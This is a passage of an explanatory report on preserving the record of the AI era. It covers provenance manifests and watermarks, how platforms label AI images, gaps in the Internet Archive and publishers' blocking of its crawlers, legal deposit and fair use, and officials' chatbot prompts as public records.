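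A camera or program that follows the standard writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It adds a checksum of the content to the manifest, much like the one in a WARC record, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A viewer's software can later recalculate the checksum and verify the signature. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do this in October 2023, and Adobe's programs and several image generators now add manifests.

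A valid signature shows that the manifest has not changed since somebody signed it, but it does not prove that its statements are true. A camera could sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing an invented event. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far in describing the signature as assurance that the signed information is accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the designers did not intend the standard to establish authenticity, and that it allows some parts of a file to change without detection.

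A missing manifest doesn't show whether a machine made an image, because most authentic photographs have none and anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that people could treat a missing manifest as suspicious only if nearly all media, including human-made media, carried one.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in the pixels or sound. Because it is part of the content, it survives more editing and copying than a manifest, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). It can also hold a pointer to a manifest stored elsewhere, which may help someone who finds a copy without its manifest. But a watermark holds less information than a manifest, and a skilled attacker may be able to copy it into a different file. Later readers would also need the software that detects the watermark, and any stored manifest would have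 to survive.

Visible labels are the easiest marks for the public to understand. A label can be part of an image, but platforms usually show it next to the image, so a person who saves only the image loses the label.

### What survives uploading and archiving

The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA manifest to eight large platforms. All eight removed the manifest, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-generated, in a description they had to open.

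Platforms can read a mark before they remove it and show a label instead, but they do so inconsistently. In its first audit, the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

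Platforms fail to recognise some AI-made images partly because companies mark files in different ways. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from the body that sets technical standards for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read the C2PA provenance data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers uploaded output from ten popular AI tools, in files with standard provenance signals, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files and commonly removed the signals. Experts also examined 500 public posts on subjects such as elections and public health. The platforms had labelled only a third of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes (realistic but false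 images, audio or video). These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

Platforms often remove a file's provenance manifest before a crawler copies the file, and a WARC file can keep a manifest only if the server sends one. Nobody appears to have tested systematically how well web archives preserve provenance data. The closest example is a quick test of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A video kept its manifest when the reporter used Sora's download button, but lost it when he right-clicked and chose "Save as". A crawler that copies the video from the page would probably get the version without a manifest.

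Archives can lose visible labels too. YouTube puts its disclosure in the expanded description, so an archive needs to save the page as well as the video. A June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, mentioned by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that AI labels did not appear on Instagram's website. A crawler visiting the website would have saved a post without the label that people saw in the app.

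### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The rule covers text as well as images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Those who use the systems have a separate duty to disclose visibly that AI generated or altered a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Most newspapers could rely on that exception, so the law may do little to change what Russell and colleagues found.

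People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from the duty to disclose. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this exemption could cover a large share of those who post deepfakes on social media. Article 50 also does not require platforms to keep the marks on files that people upload. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but does not make them compulsory.

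For historians, 2 August 2026 will be a useful but rough dividing line. An unmarked image from before then may have come from an AI system that added no marks. A later one may have come from an older system during the extra four months or from a company that ignored the law, or a platform may have removed its mark.

### Saving human writing and AI output

John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer and former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, runs lowbackgroundsteel.ai. The site lists collections of text, images and video from before AI output became common, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the computer code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020. It is named after steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Scientists have used this steel in sensitive radiation detectors because it is free of fallout.

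The detector studies give a practical reason to keep such collections. Without their 30 old crawls, Visokay and colleagues would have had no good way to discover that Open Pangram mistakenly flagged more than a quarter of bilingual pages. When a page was copied matters more than the date it carries. Graphite tested its detectors on articles dated before ChatGPT, but apparently took them from a March 2026 crawl. Their owners may have rewritten some with AI in the meantime, a problem that a 2021 snapshot avoids.

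Archives that kept only human writing would lose part of the history of the 2020s. They would also have to decide which recent pages to leave out, and an archive that used Open Pangram to decide would leave out a good deal of human writing too.

Researchers need AI output to measure how much a detector misses, and suitable output is already hard to find. The only non-English test collection that Visokay and colleagues could use contained text from models of around 2023, although the web pages in their study ran to August 2026. Detectors can also miss text from older models. Dolezal and colleagues found that the Pangram detector they used did not detect text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two early OpenAI models. A detector from 2040 may also miss text from the models of 2026.

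The most useful samples would be labeled with the model, the date, the prompt and any later human editing. Archives already hold many web pages from before 2022, but researchers can collect new samples from 2026 models only while those models are still running.

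## Why are there growing gaps in the archived news?

News pages are missing from web archives for two reasons. In 2025, part of the Internet Archive's crawling and indexing broke down. Since that year, hundreds of news sites have also tried to block its crawlers, mostly because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine. Both problems affect the study of AI in the news, because anyone retesting the articles in a study such as Russell and colleagues' may need archived copies.

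### The missing homepages of 2025

A news site's homepage shows which stories its editors considered most important at a given hour and how they worded them. Snapshots of other companies' homepages can also settle political arguments. In 2018 Donald Trump complained that Google's homepage had not promoted his State of the Union address, and Google refuted him with a copy of the page from the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said at the time that copying the homepage every ten minutes was the Internet Archive's job, not Google's.

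In October 2025, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted the Wayback Machine's homepage snapshots for 100 major news sites. The research blog beSpacific's *Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* gives the totals as 1.2 million from 1 January to 15 May and 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October, a fall of 87%. The daily average fell from about 89 snapshots per site to about 11. Nieman Lab also found that snapshots of US government homepages fell similarly while the Trump administration was changing government pages, often without disclosing it.

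Eleven snapshots a day would still be a good record, but some sites had far fewer. The Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper in Ukraine, went from an average of 85 snapshots a day to one, and had none on 52 days. Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* reports that one of those days was 7 September, when a Russian drone attack on Kyiv killed four people and injured 40. The next snapshot came more than 24 hours after the attack.

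Graham gave Nieman Lab two explanations, according to The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately*. Some archiving projects had broken down in May, so the Archive had made fewer copies of some homepages, although the processes that save individual articles were still working. The Archive also had not yet built indexes for some of its copies, so readers could not find them and those pages looked as if they had never been saved. Graham attributed the indexing delay to "resource allocation" and said that the Archive had fixed the breakdown.

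Unindexed snapshots can reappear, but the Archive cannot go back to copy a homepage it missed on 7 September 2025. When Nieman Lab repeated its count on 19 October, the total for the same months was lower than on 7 October. This may be because some pages were dropping out of a short-lived index while the Archive moved them to the next one, as Graham told a group of librarians in a November message included in beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages* (2025). He hoped that new hardware would bring the indexes mostly up to date by the end of the year, and he assured the librarians that no archives were disappearing.

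That assurance can only cover copies the Archive had made. Neither the Archive nor Nieman Lab appears to have published a later count, so it is unclear how many of the missing snapshots have come back or how many ever existed. Nieman Lab released its data, so anyone could find the first number by counting the snapshots of the same 100 homepages again.

The problem did not show in the Archive's overall totals. Graham told the librarians that it was still archiving more than a billion addresses a day. A historian therefore has to check coverage for each site and each day.

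Another interruption came in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. *Web Archive in 2026*, a blog post by Archivarix, a company that restores websites from archived copies, reports that a cyberattack took the Archive offline for several days. The Wayback Machine returned on October 14 in read-only mode, so people could view old snapshots but not save new ones. Full service did not resume until the end of the month.

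### What the counts of blocking measure

Nieman Lab also keeps the best-known count of sites that restrict the Archive. In January 2026, its reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites on a list kept by the journalist Ben Welsh and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Archive. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes their finding that 87% of the 241 sites belonged to USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper group, formerly called Gannett.

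That company owned about 210 of the sites on the list, or 18%, so nearly all of its sites must have had such a rule. Only about 30 of the other 950 or so did. One company's decision therefore accounted for most of the January figure.

By May, the restrictions had spread to other owners. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 sites with restrictions, of which 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. Five of the country's seven largest local news publishers were involved: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

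Deck and Tameez widened their search between January and May. They looked at some sites that were not on Welsh's list and added Heritrix, a crawler they had since confirmed was the Archive's. Some of the 141 additional sites may therefore already have had a rule in January, so the increase does not measure how many publishers changed their minds. The May count seems to be the latest, since the Internet Archive's reading list on the dispute contained nothing newer when staff last updated it on 26 June.

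These counts show what publishers want to block, which may differ from what the Archive has failed to save. The Intercept (2023) reports that in 2017 the Archive announced it would stop following robots.txt for all sites, as it already had for government and military ones, and that owners could ask for exclusion by email instead. If it still works that way, a robots.txt rule may have no effect by itself. Graham also told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine does not use one of the crawlers in their count, which they kept because publishers name it in the belief that it belongs to the Archive. To find out how many of the 382 sites have gaps, somebody would have to compare their snapshots from before and after each rule appeared.

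Publishers also have motives other than AI for limiting archiving. According to The Intercept, The New York Times added a rule against a crawler associated with the Internet Archive in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and some Times articles were unavailable in the Wayback Machine by 2023.

### How publishers keep pages out

The New York Times confirmed to Nieman Lab that it is "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, which means its server rejects their requests. At the end of 2025, it also named one of the crawlers in its robots.txt file, which only requests that crawlers stay away. A hard block prevents new snapshots from the day it takes effect. The public will have no independent copy of pages published after that unless another institution saves them.

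When a site is excluded from public display, the Archive itself blocks access to the site's snapshots. Anyone who looks up The Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. newspaper in Iowa, gets a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". Because the exclusion applies to the address, it can also hide snapshots from years before the AI dispute. But the Archive may still have those files, so a later agreement could make them visible again.

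The Guardian worked out narrower limits with the Archive. It removed itself from the Archive's APIs and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's address search, but its homepages and topic pages remain available. Later readers will be able to see which headlines The Guardian put at the top of its homepage but may not be able to open the articles, which is roughly the opposite of the gap in 2025.

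Reddit, a site with thousands of forums where users post and discuss links, restricted the Archive's access in August 2025. Ars Technica's *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping* reports that the Wayback Machine can now save only Reddit's homepage. It will have a daily record of popular posts and headlines, but not the discussions, user profiles or posts that were later deleted. Anyone studying how much of a political discussion on Reddit was AI-generated would have to get the comments from Reddit or a private collection.

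All of these restrictions make the surviving record less representative. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argues that future historians will have content farms and conspiracy sites from 2025 but not The New York Times. The gaps could also bias studies of AI-generated text in either direction. Russell and colleagues found much less AI use at large newspapers than at small ones, so an archive without the large newspapers would make AI use in the press look more common than it was, while one without the small local papers would make it look rarer.

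### Do archives supply AI companies with news?

Publishers fear that AI companies that cannot take articles from a newspaper's site, or do not want to pay for them, will take archived copies instead. A Times spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine offers "unfettered access" to the paper's content, including to AI companies. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn, who runs licensing at The Guardian, as calling the Archive's API "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. He considers the Wayback Machine itself less risky because its data is not as well organised.

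Publishers also have legal and financial concerns. The Times, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and a freely available copy of an article makes it harder to sell a licence for it. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes Nick Heer, a designer and developer who writes Pixel Envy, on a further difficulty. A newspaper can use robots.txt to turn AI crawlers away from its own site, but neither the Archive nor the AI companies apply those rules to the archived copies.

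Graham replied in Techdirt that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that the Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages and watches for scraping, the automated copying of pages in large numbers. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, he considers the publishers' reasons "unfounded" because any risk comes from access to saved pages, which the Archive can restrict while keeping the copies.

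The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that the Times and others are cutting off a record that historians and journalists have relied on for decades. It also argues that blocking the Archive will not stop AI companies from training on news. They can try to take articles directly from publishers' sites. A website operator who commented on Masnick's article described AI crawlers that got around each new barrier by switching to cloud services and household internet connections.

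Reddit has made the most direct claim that scraping has happened, saying it learned that AI companies had taken its data from the Wayback Machine. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025) reports that they allegedly did so after Reddit had restricted them on its own site. Reddit did not name the companies. It also sells its data to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to block other ways of getting it, though its claim could still be true.

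Older evidence that archived copies have ended up in training data comes from C4, a dataset that Google made for training language models. The Washington Post analysed C4 in 2023, and Archivarix reports that the Wayback Machine's address was among the 200 most represented in it. But Google built C4 from an April 2019 scan by Common Crawl, whose crawler presumably reached the Wayback Machine by following links. The analysis does not show that Google went to the Archive to get around a restriction, or how many of the copied pages were news. Archivarix also mentions that an AI company's requests caused an outage at the Archive, which suggests that some developers do collect from it directly.

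Deck and Tameez report that no news publisher has confirmed a case of its articles being scraped from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian told Nieman Lab that it had acted as a precaution. In its FAQ on the dispute, the Internet Archive cites Deck when it calls the publishers' concerns unfounded, but Deck said only that the publishers had no direct evidence. They would have trouble getting any, because a program that copies an article from the Wayback Machine sends its request to the Archive's server, and the request never appears in the newspaper's own logs. The Archive could do more to settle the question by publishing figures on the scraping it detects.

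The publishers' worry is therefore plausible, and calling it "unfounded" goes too far. But Reddit described a problem with access to existing copies. Blocking new snapshots doesn't remove those copies, and it prevents people from reading archived copies of later articles even decades from now, when their commercial value may be small.

### What a publisher's own database leaves out

Large newspapers keep databases of their articles, and the Times will probably be able to supply its 2026 reporting in 2050. But publishing software normally shows readers only the current version of an article. If an editor rewrites a sentence without adding a correction, only staff can see the earlier version, if the system saved it.

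Suppose a newspaper publishes an article at nine with a quotation that a language model invented, and an editor quietly deletes the quotation at eleven. The website then has an accurate article. A snapshot from ten would show what the first readers saw, and comparing it with one from noon would show that the article had changed. The same comparison could show that a publisher had added or removed a notice about its use of AI.

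Homepages are even harder to reconstruct because they are temporary arrangements of items from the database. Editors move stories up and down during the day and may give them headlines that differ from those on the articles. A complete set of articles would not show which story was at the top when most people visited.

An outside copy is also useful because the publisher does not control it. If a politician says a newspaper altered an article after a complaint, the newspaper's own files are weaker evidence than a dated copy from a library with no stake in the argument.

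Many newsrooms do not keep even the articles. beSpacific's *To preserve their work and drafts of history* mentions a 2021 Reynolds Journalism Institute study in which only seven of 24 newsrooms were fully preserving their news content. The same piece notes that MTV took down all of MTV News in June 2024. In a podcast that the Archive quotes, Graham recalls that a senior researcher at The New York Times thanked him for material that the newspaper could not find in its own archives. Graham is an interested party, but his anecdote fits the Reynolds finding.

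Local reporters depend on archived news more than most. B.J. Mendelson edits The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter covering a part of New York State with few surviving news outlets. Deck and Tameez quote him as saying he relies heavily on archived articles from newspapers that have closed.

Coverage was thin even before the recent gaps. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, and that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from the whole decade had vanished. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages, according to the Archive's FAQ.

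### Saving pages when they change

If archives cannot visit every page often enough, website owners or readers could send them pages to save. Yorulmazlar (2026), in *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving*, tried this with his old school's website, that of the Pakistan Embassy International School and College Tehran. The school had changed its web address, principal and building within about two years of his graduation. The old address now leads to the new site, and the earlier site's contents are no longer visible there.

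In January 2026, Yorulmazlar wrote a program that started from the school's homepage, followed its internal links, and submitted the pages, photographs and documents it found to the Wayback Machine. GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs on a schedule, ran it six times a day for just under four hours each time. A full pass would have taken 10 to 12 hours, which was longer than GitHub allowed, so Yorulmazlar had the program shuffle its list before each run to give every page a roughly equal chance of being saved. In a fixed order, it would have saved the first pages repeatedly and seldom reached the last.

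The program ran about 580 times by mid-April and used nearly 2,500 hours of computing time, without a paid server or institutional support. It then stopped because GitHub switches off scheduled programs in public projects after 60 days without activity, and Yorulmazlar didn't notice for 12 days. He concludes that an archiving system needs an alarm that tells someone when it stops working. The Wayback Machine's much larger breakdown in 2025 supports this, since it began in May and Nieman Lab didn't publish its count until October.

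The experiment shows that one person can cheaply keep submitting a small site. It shows less about how well the pages survived, because Yorulmazlar did not fully check whether the snapshots were complete or displayed properly. The method was also wasteful, because the program could not detect whether pages had changed and saved some of them more than fifty times.

Yorulmazlar would prefer publishing software such as WordPress to save a page whenever its owner makes a meaningful change. He did not build or test this, but it would suit news well, because each silent edit would leave a copy of the earlier wording. However, the publisher would have to switch it on. An outsider using a program like Yorulmazlar's could not get around a publisher's technical block, because the Wayback Machine still has to fetch the submitted page from the publisher's server.

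### Saving now and opening later

An archive can save a page without showing it, so it could copy the news today and open the copies to the public after an agreed delay. The website operator who commented on Masnick's article proposed a version of this, in which publishers would send the Internet Archive a private feed of everything they publish. He said he had made similar arrangements with some academics. Graham says the Archive is talking to many publishers, but none of the large ones in the dispute appears to have announced such a delay.

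The usefulness of the copies would depend on how the Archive obtained them. A feed contains only what the publisher chooses to send, which might leave out the homepage and earlier versions of articles. If the publisher instead let the Archive's crawlers in and delayed only the public display, the copies would remain independent. Publishers might still object, because old articles keep some of their value as training data long after readers have lost interest. A ten-year delay would also prevent reporters from using the copies to check what a site displayed last week.

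Tighter limits on bulk access would avoid the delay but could hamper research. Dolezal and colleagues needed a large sample of pages from the Wayback Machine to estimate how much new writing on the web is AI-generated. Ordinary readers can run into such limits too. One commenter on Masnick's article complained in February that the Archive had locked him out after he viewed a handful of pages. An archive could make exceptions for approved researchers, or let people read restricted copies only on its own premises, as some national libraries do with websites they collect under legal deposit laws.

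## What do national libraries and public records laws preserve?

Legal deposit laws entitle certain libraries to a copy of whatever publishers issue in their country. These laws began with printed books, and several European countries have extended them to websites. A library with this right doesn't need a newspaper's consent to copy its website, whereas the Internet Archive in effect does, but the library usually has to restrict who can read the copies. The United States has no equivalent for most of the web. Public records laws cover documents that governments produce, which may include an official's exchanges with a chatbot.

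### Copying without permission

In Britain, *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* allow six libraries to request online works by sending a crawler. A site counts as British if its address relates to the UK or if any of the work of creating or publishing it takes place there, so the right covers a London newsroom's .com site. It does not cover works that consist only of sound or film, or personal material that only a restricted group can see.

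The libraries copy at least four million websites once a year, according to the British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving*, and crawl selected sites at other times. They leave out services that are mainly audio or video, such as YouTube, according to the National Library of Scotland's *What we archive*. The collection would therefore include a news article about a fake YouTube video of a candidate, but usually not the video itself.

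The Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF) can likewise copy websites without asking permission or paying (BnF, *Understanding web legal deposit*). BnF's *Guide Archives internet* (2025) lists .fr sites, and others whose producers are based in France or whose content originates there, as what it collects. BnF's 2023 annual crawl started from 5.7 million domains, with a limit of 2,200 addresses each (BnF, 2024). It saved 3.2 billion addresses, an average of about 550 per domain, so most sites probably fell well below the limit. A daily newspaper can publish more than 2,200 articles in a few months, so an annual crawl of that size would save only some of them. Librarians therefore need the separate crawls described in BnF's *Web legal deposit instructions*, which visit selected sites from once a year to several times a day.

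Germany's national library has had a mandate to collect websites since 2006, but its librarians choose sites individually. By one count, it held about 9,000 sites when there were 17 million registered .de domains. Knowing that a country has legal deposit for websites therefore gives a historian little idea of how much its library saved.

### Robots.txt, passwords and social media

Neither the British nor the French libraries have to obey robots.txt. The BnF may ignore it to collect files needed to reconstruct a site's original form, such as images and style sheets. The British crawler generally follows robots.txt but can ignore it for similar reasons. In practice, a British publisher can keep the crawler out by naming it in robots.txt or blocking its network address. The National Library of Scotland warns publishers that this obstructs the library's legal duties, but no such duty is involved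 when a newspaper blocks the Internet Archive.

British law also covers works behind paywalls. If a library gives a publisher a month's written notice, its request for a login page counts as a request for the works behind it, and the crawler must use any login details the publisher supplies. But the National Library of Scotland doesn't currently crawl pages behind a login. It contacts the publisher to arrange delivery separately, so how much subscriber-only news survives depends on those arrangements. The BnF's ordinary crawls cover only the public sections of sites.

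In France, legal deposit covers public social media posts but not private pages or messages. The BnF's collections include the accounts of election candidates. It collects from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, but its crawlers have been unable to collect from X (formerly Twitter) since June 2023, when the platform changed its terms of access. Ina, the French audiovisual institute, holds 1.2 billion tweets, with 200 million photographs and 25 million videos, according to Byrne (2026), in *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive*. Susan Thomas of Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, who contributed to the same report, notes that institutions built such datasets before platforms tightened access.

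Nicola Bingham, the British Library's lead curator of web archives, found at the April 2026 conference that crawling had become much harder than a few years earlier. Websites now use AI to detect crawlers, set puzzles to block them, or charge for each crawl. These barriers can affect libraries' crawlers as well as AI companies', whatever legal rights the libraries have. British curators use Browsertrix, a browser-based tool, to capture social media for their election collections.

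Chatbot answers are hard to preserve for legal as well as technical reasons. Legal deposit applies to published works, and an answer that a model writes for one person may not count as published.

### Reading the copies

In Britain, readers have to visit a deposit library, and each library can show a given work to only one reader at a time. *User access*, a guide to legal deposit, explains that this restriction imitates the natural limit on a printed book or CD-ROM. At least seven days must pass between a work's delivery and its first reading. If access would unreasonably harm a copyright owner's interests, the owner can ask a library to withhold the work for up to three years, and can renew the request.

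Readers may not download pages, take screenshots or photograph the screen, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available*. Someone checking the wording of one article could take notes in pencil, but Visokay and colleagues could not have run detectors over five million pages under these rules. The regulations allow a library to use the collection for its own non-commercial research, so its staff could run such a study and publish the totals.

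In France, accredited researchers can use individual workstations at the BnF and at regional deposit libraries. The BnF also publishes lists of the web addresses it has selected, including social media accounts, so researchers can check them before they travel.

A cyberattack in October 2023 took the UK Web Archive offline, cutting off even reading-room access. Reading rooms have regained some electronic books and journals, but Bingham (2026) wrote in *The UK Web Archive* in January that the library hoped to restore the web archive towards the middle of the year. The library does not appear to have announced that the archive is back. Staff continued to collect new sites during the closure, using crawlers on Amazon's servers.

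British law gives an unusually strong guarantee that deposited non-print works will be kept. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Guidance on the Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* (2013) explains that the libraries must keep at least one copy of every work, even one that a publisher released by mistake, though they can close it to readers. If a newspaper deleted an article after a complaint, a deposited copy would survive. The libraries are also protected from copyright claims for anything the regulations allow them to do.

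### American archives and fair use

American deposit law exempts most works that appear only online. An American archive that copies a newspaper's website without permission therefore relies mainly on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. An archive has a good argument about purpose, since it copies pages for reference and research. Its argument is weaker about the amount taken, because it copies whole pages, and about the market, because newspapers now sell access to old articles and license them to AI companies.

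No American court appears to have decided whether the Wayback Machine's copying as a whole is fair use. The closest ruling in its favour is probably *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a federal court in Nevada accepted Google's practice of storing and displaying copies of web pages. The author who sued had known how to opt out but chose not to, so a publisher that has explicitly refused archiving could argue that its case is different.

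In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a law firm had used the Wayback Machine to view and print an opponent's old web pages, some of which were accessible because a robots.txt block had malfunctioned. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that the firm had not bypassed a technical barrier and that its copying was fair use. The decision helps lawyers and researchers who consult archived pages, but it did not settle whether the Internet Archive could legally copy the pages for its collection.

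The legal effect of robots.txt also depends on the kind of claim, so a website owner might lose on one claim and win on another. Chang and He (2025) examine it under contract, copyright and tort (the law of civil wrongs).

The Internet Archive's best-known defeat came in September 2024, when an appeals court upheld the ruling in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* that lending complete digital copies of books was not fair use, as Red Pepper reports. Record companies also sued the Archive over digitised recordings, and the parties settled in 2025. Neither case decided anything about web pages, but a newspaper could use the publishers' argument that free copies replace paid ones.

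The more immediate danger was financial. Publishers and record labels had sought hundreds of millions of dollars from the Internet Archive, which had a yearly budget of about $28 million, according to Michigan Public's *As the Trump administration purges web pages*. A large enough judgment over old music recordings could have closed the Wayback Machine too.

American government pages are much easier to preserve because federal employees' official work has no copyright in the United States. Anyone may copy and republish it, which proved useful in May 2026.

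### The press releases removed in May 2026

That month, the Department of Justice removed 4,772 press releases of the US Attorney's Office in Washington, nearly the office's whole public archive. Hundreds concerned people charged over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* lists each removed release with archived evidence. An earlier Department of Justice listing showed 5,118 releases from the office, so the department removed about 93% of the archive if the office published few more in between.

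The Justice Department removed news releases from its website without announcing it. It acknowledged the removal after journalists, including Meryl Kornfield of The Washington Post, noticed that the releases had disappeared. The department called the information "partisan propaganda", according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Trump's Justice Department scrubs its website of news releases*.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, set out to restore the pages about the attack. McBrien, Feinberg and Wittes (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write programs to find and recover them, as they describe in *The Justice Department Erases History; Lawfare Restores It*. Some addresses returned a "not found" error. Many others loaded successfully but held an empty page of 2.6 kilobytes, so a program that checked only status codes would have counted them as intact.

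The programs searched the Wayback Machine's index for every address it had saved under the relevant parts of the Justice Department and FBI sites, and selected pages about 6 January by keyword. For each page, they prioritised the largest snapshot from before 25 May, to avoid recovering one without the page's content. After two rounds of retries, they had recovered 5,769 of 6,055 pages, each with a link to the snapshot it came from. Most were FBI "Wanted" pages, and 1,144 were the Washington office's press releases about defendants.

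That last figure is about a quarter of the 4,772 releases in the Internet Archive's inventory. The keyword search may have missed some, but the removal evidently went well beyond the 6 January cases, the only ones the department addressed in its public explanation.

Claude also wrote Lawfare's description of the method, which wrongly stated that the Wayback Machine had never crawled the 286 missing pages. An editor's note now explains that the Internet Archive had saved all of them. Lawfare had disclosed that it used Claude and had checked only a sample of the results by hand. Without the links and the correction, a later reader could have mistaken the model's error for a gap in the archive.

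Other removals have left gaps. Within six weeks of Trump's return to office in 2025, the Internet Archive had catalogued about 73,000 missing government pages. It had no copy of a report on bird flu and pets that appeared only briefly on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But it has 879 snapshots of another CDC page, on vaccine safety. The snapshots show four versions of the page, so researchers can closely date each of the three changes.

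Private records can fill some gaps. OPB's *Trump DOJ mass-deletes info on Jan. 6 riot cases* (2026) reports that NPR keeps a database of nearly 1,600 criminal cases from the Capitol attack, with charges and sentences. The database would not show how the government described the cases to the public.

These removals also affect the study of AI answers. When AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 election, it sent users to official websites. To judge how helpful that was, a historian would need to know what those sites contained that day.

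In Britain, the National Archives runs a separate web archive for central government that anyone can read online. The archive's search covers the text of scanned documents as well as ordinary pages, according to The National Archives' *UK Government Web Archive now even better*. British official pages are therefore much easier to consult than British newspapers in the deposit libraries.

### Are an official's prompts public records?

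The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve their records, but an agency can take a press release off its website and still keep it in its files. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, warned the Justice Department that permanently erasing the press releases would violate the Act.

The Act defines a record as recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that deserves preservation, either as evidence of what the agency did or for its content. On a plain reading, this can include a prompt, a chatbot's output and a draft that a model wrote.

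Federal regulations set a further test for working drafts. Agencies must keep a draft if an official circulated it to colleagues for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps to explain a decision or policy. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for a briefing, rewrites it alone and circulates only the new version. The agency might not have to keep the chatbot's draft. If the official instead circulates the chatbot's draft and colleagues add substantive comments, the agency would probably have to keep the annotated copy. Historians could then have the final briefing and the comments but not the prompt, which might be the best evidence of what the official wanted.

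Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept, because agencies' schedules allow them to destroy short-lived and intermediate records once they are no longer useful. The answers of a government chatbot such as America.gov should be kept longer than an official's request to shorten an email, because they are what the government told the public.

The UK's Public Records Act 1958 also defines records to include information in any medium. Departments select what to keep permanently and normally transfer it to the National Archives by the time it is 20 years old. A minister's prompt from 2026 might therefore become available there in 2046 if the department had saved and selected it.

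Freedom of information law offers a quicker route. In March 2025, New Scientist used it to obtain the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. His questions included why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. This shows officials' prompts can be disclosable, but a request succeeds only if the department still holds the text. When an official uses a personal account, the only copies may be with that person and the AI company.

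### Library collections about AI

The International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), an association of national libraries and other web archives, began a collection on artificial intelligence in 2019. Curators from the National Library of Estonia, Stanford University and the Library of Congress led it. IIPC's *Content Development Working Group* lists four criteria for joint collections. The subject must interest many members, cross national borders and fall outside any single member's responsibility. The collection must also be more valuable to researchers than one library's would be.

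An Archive-It listing that appears to be this collection has 373 entries. They include the websites of research laboratories and artists, a student blog from Strasbourg and the AI section of Le Figaro, a French newspaper. The collection is a useful record of what people wrote about AI before ChatGPT, but it was not designed to preserve the output of AI systems. The consortium lists no later collection on the subject.

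Libraries may be slow to start one. Gil Hoggarth, who leads the British Library's technical work on web archiving, expected AI to feature in many sessions at the 2026 conference and was surprised how little it came up. Yet AI systems' answers about elections in different countries seem to meet all four of the consortium's criteria.

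## How can the answers of search engines and chatbots be recorded?

Researchers record AI answers by writing programs that send questions to search engines and chatbots and save the answers. One saved answer is weak evidence of what other people received, because answers vary with the wording of the question, the user's device, location and account, and the date. They can also differ even when all of these are the same.

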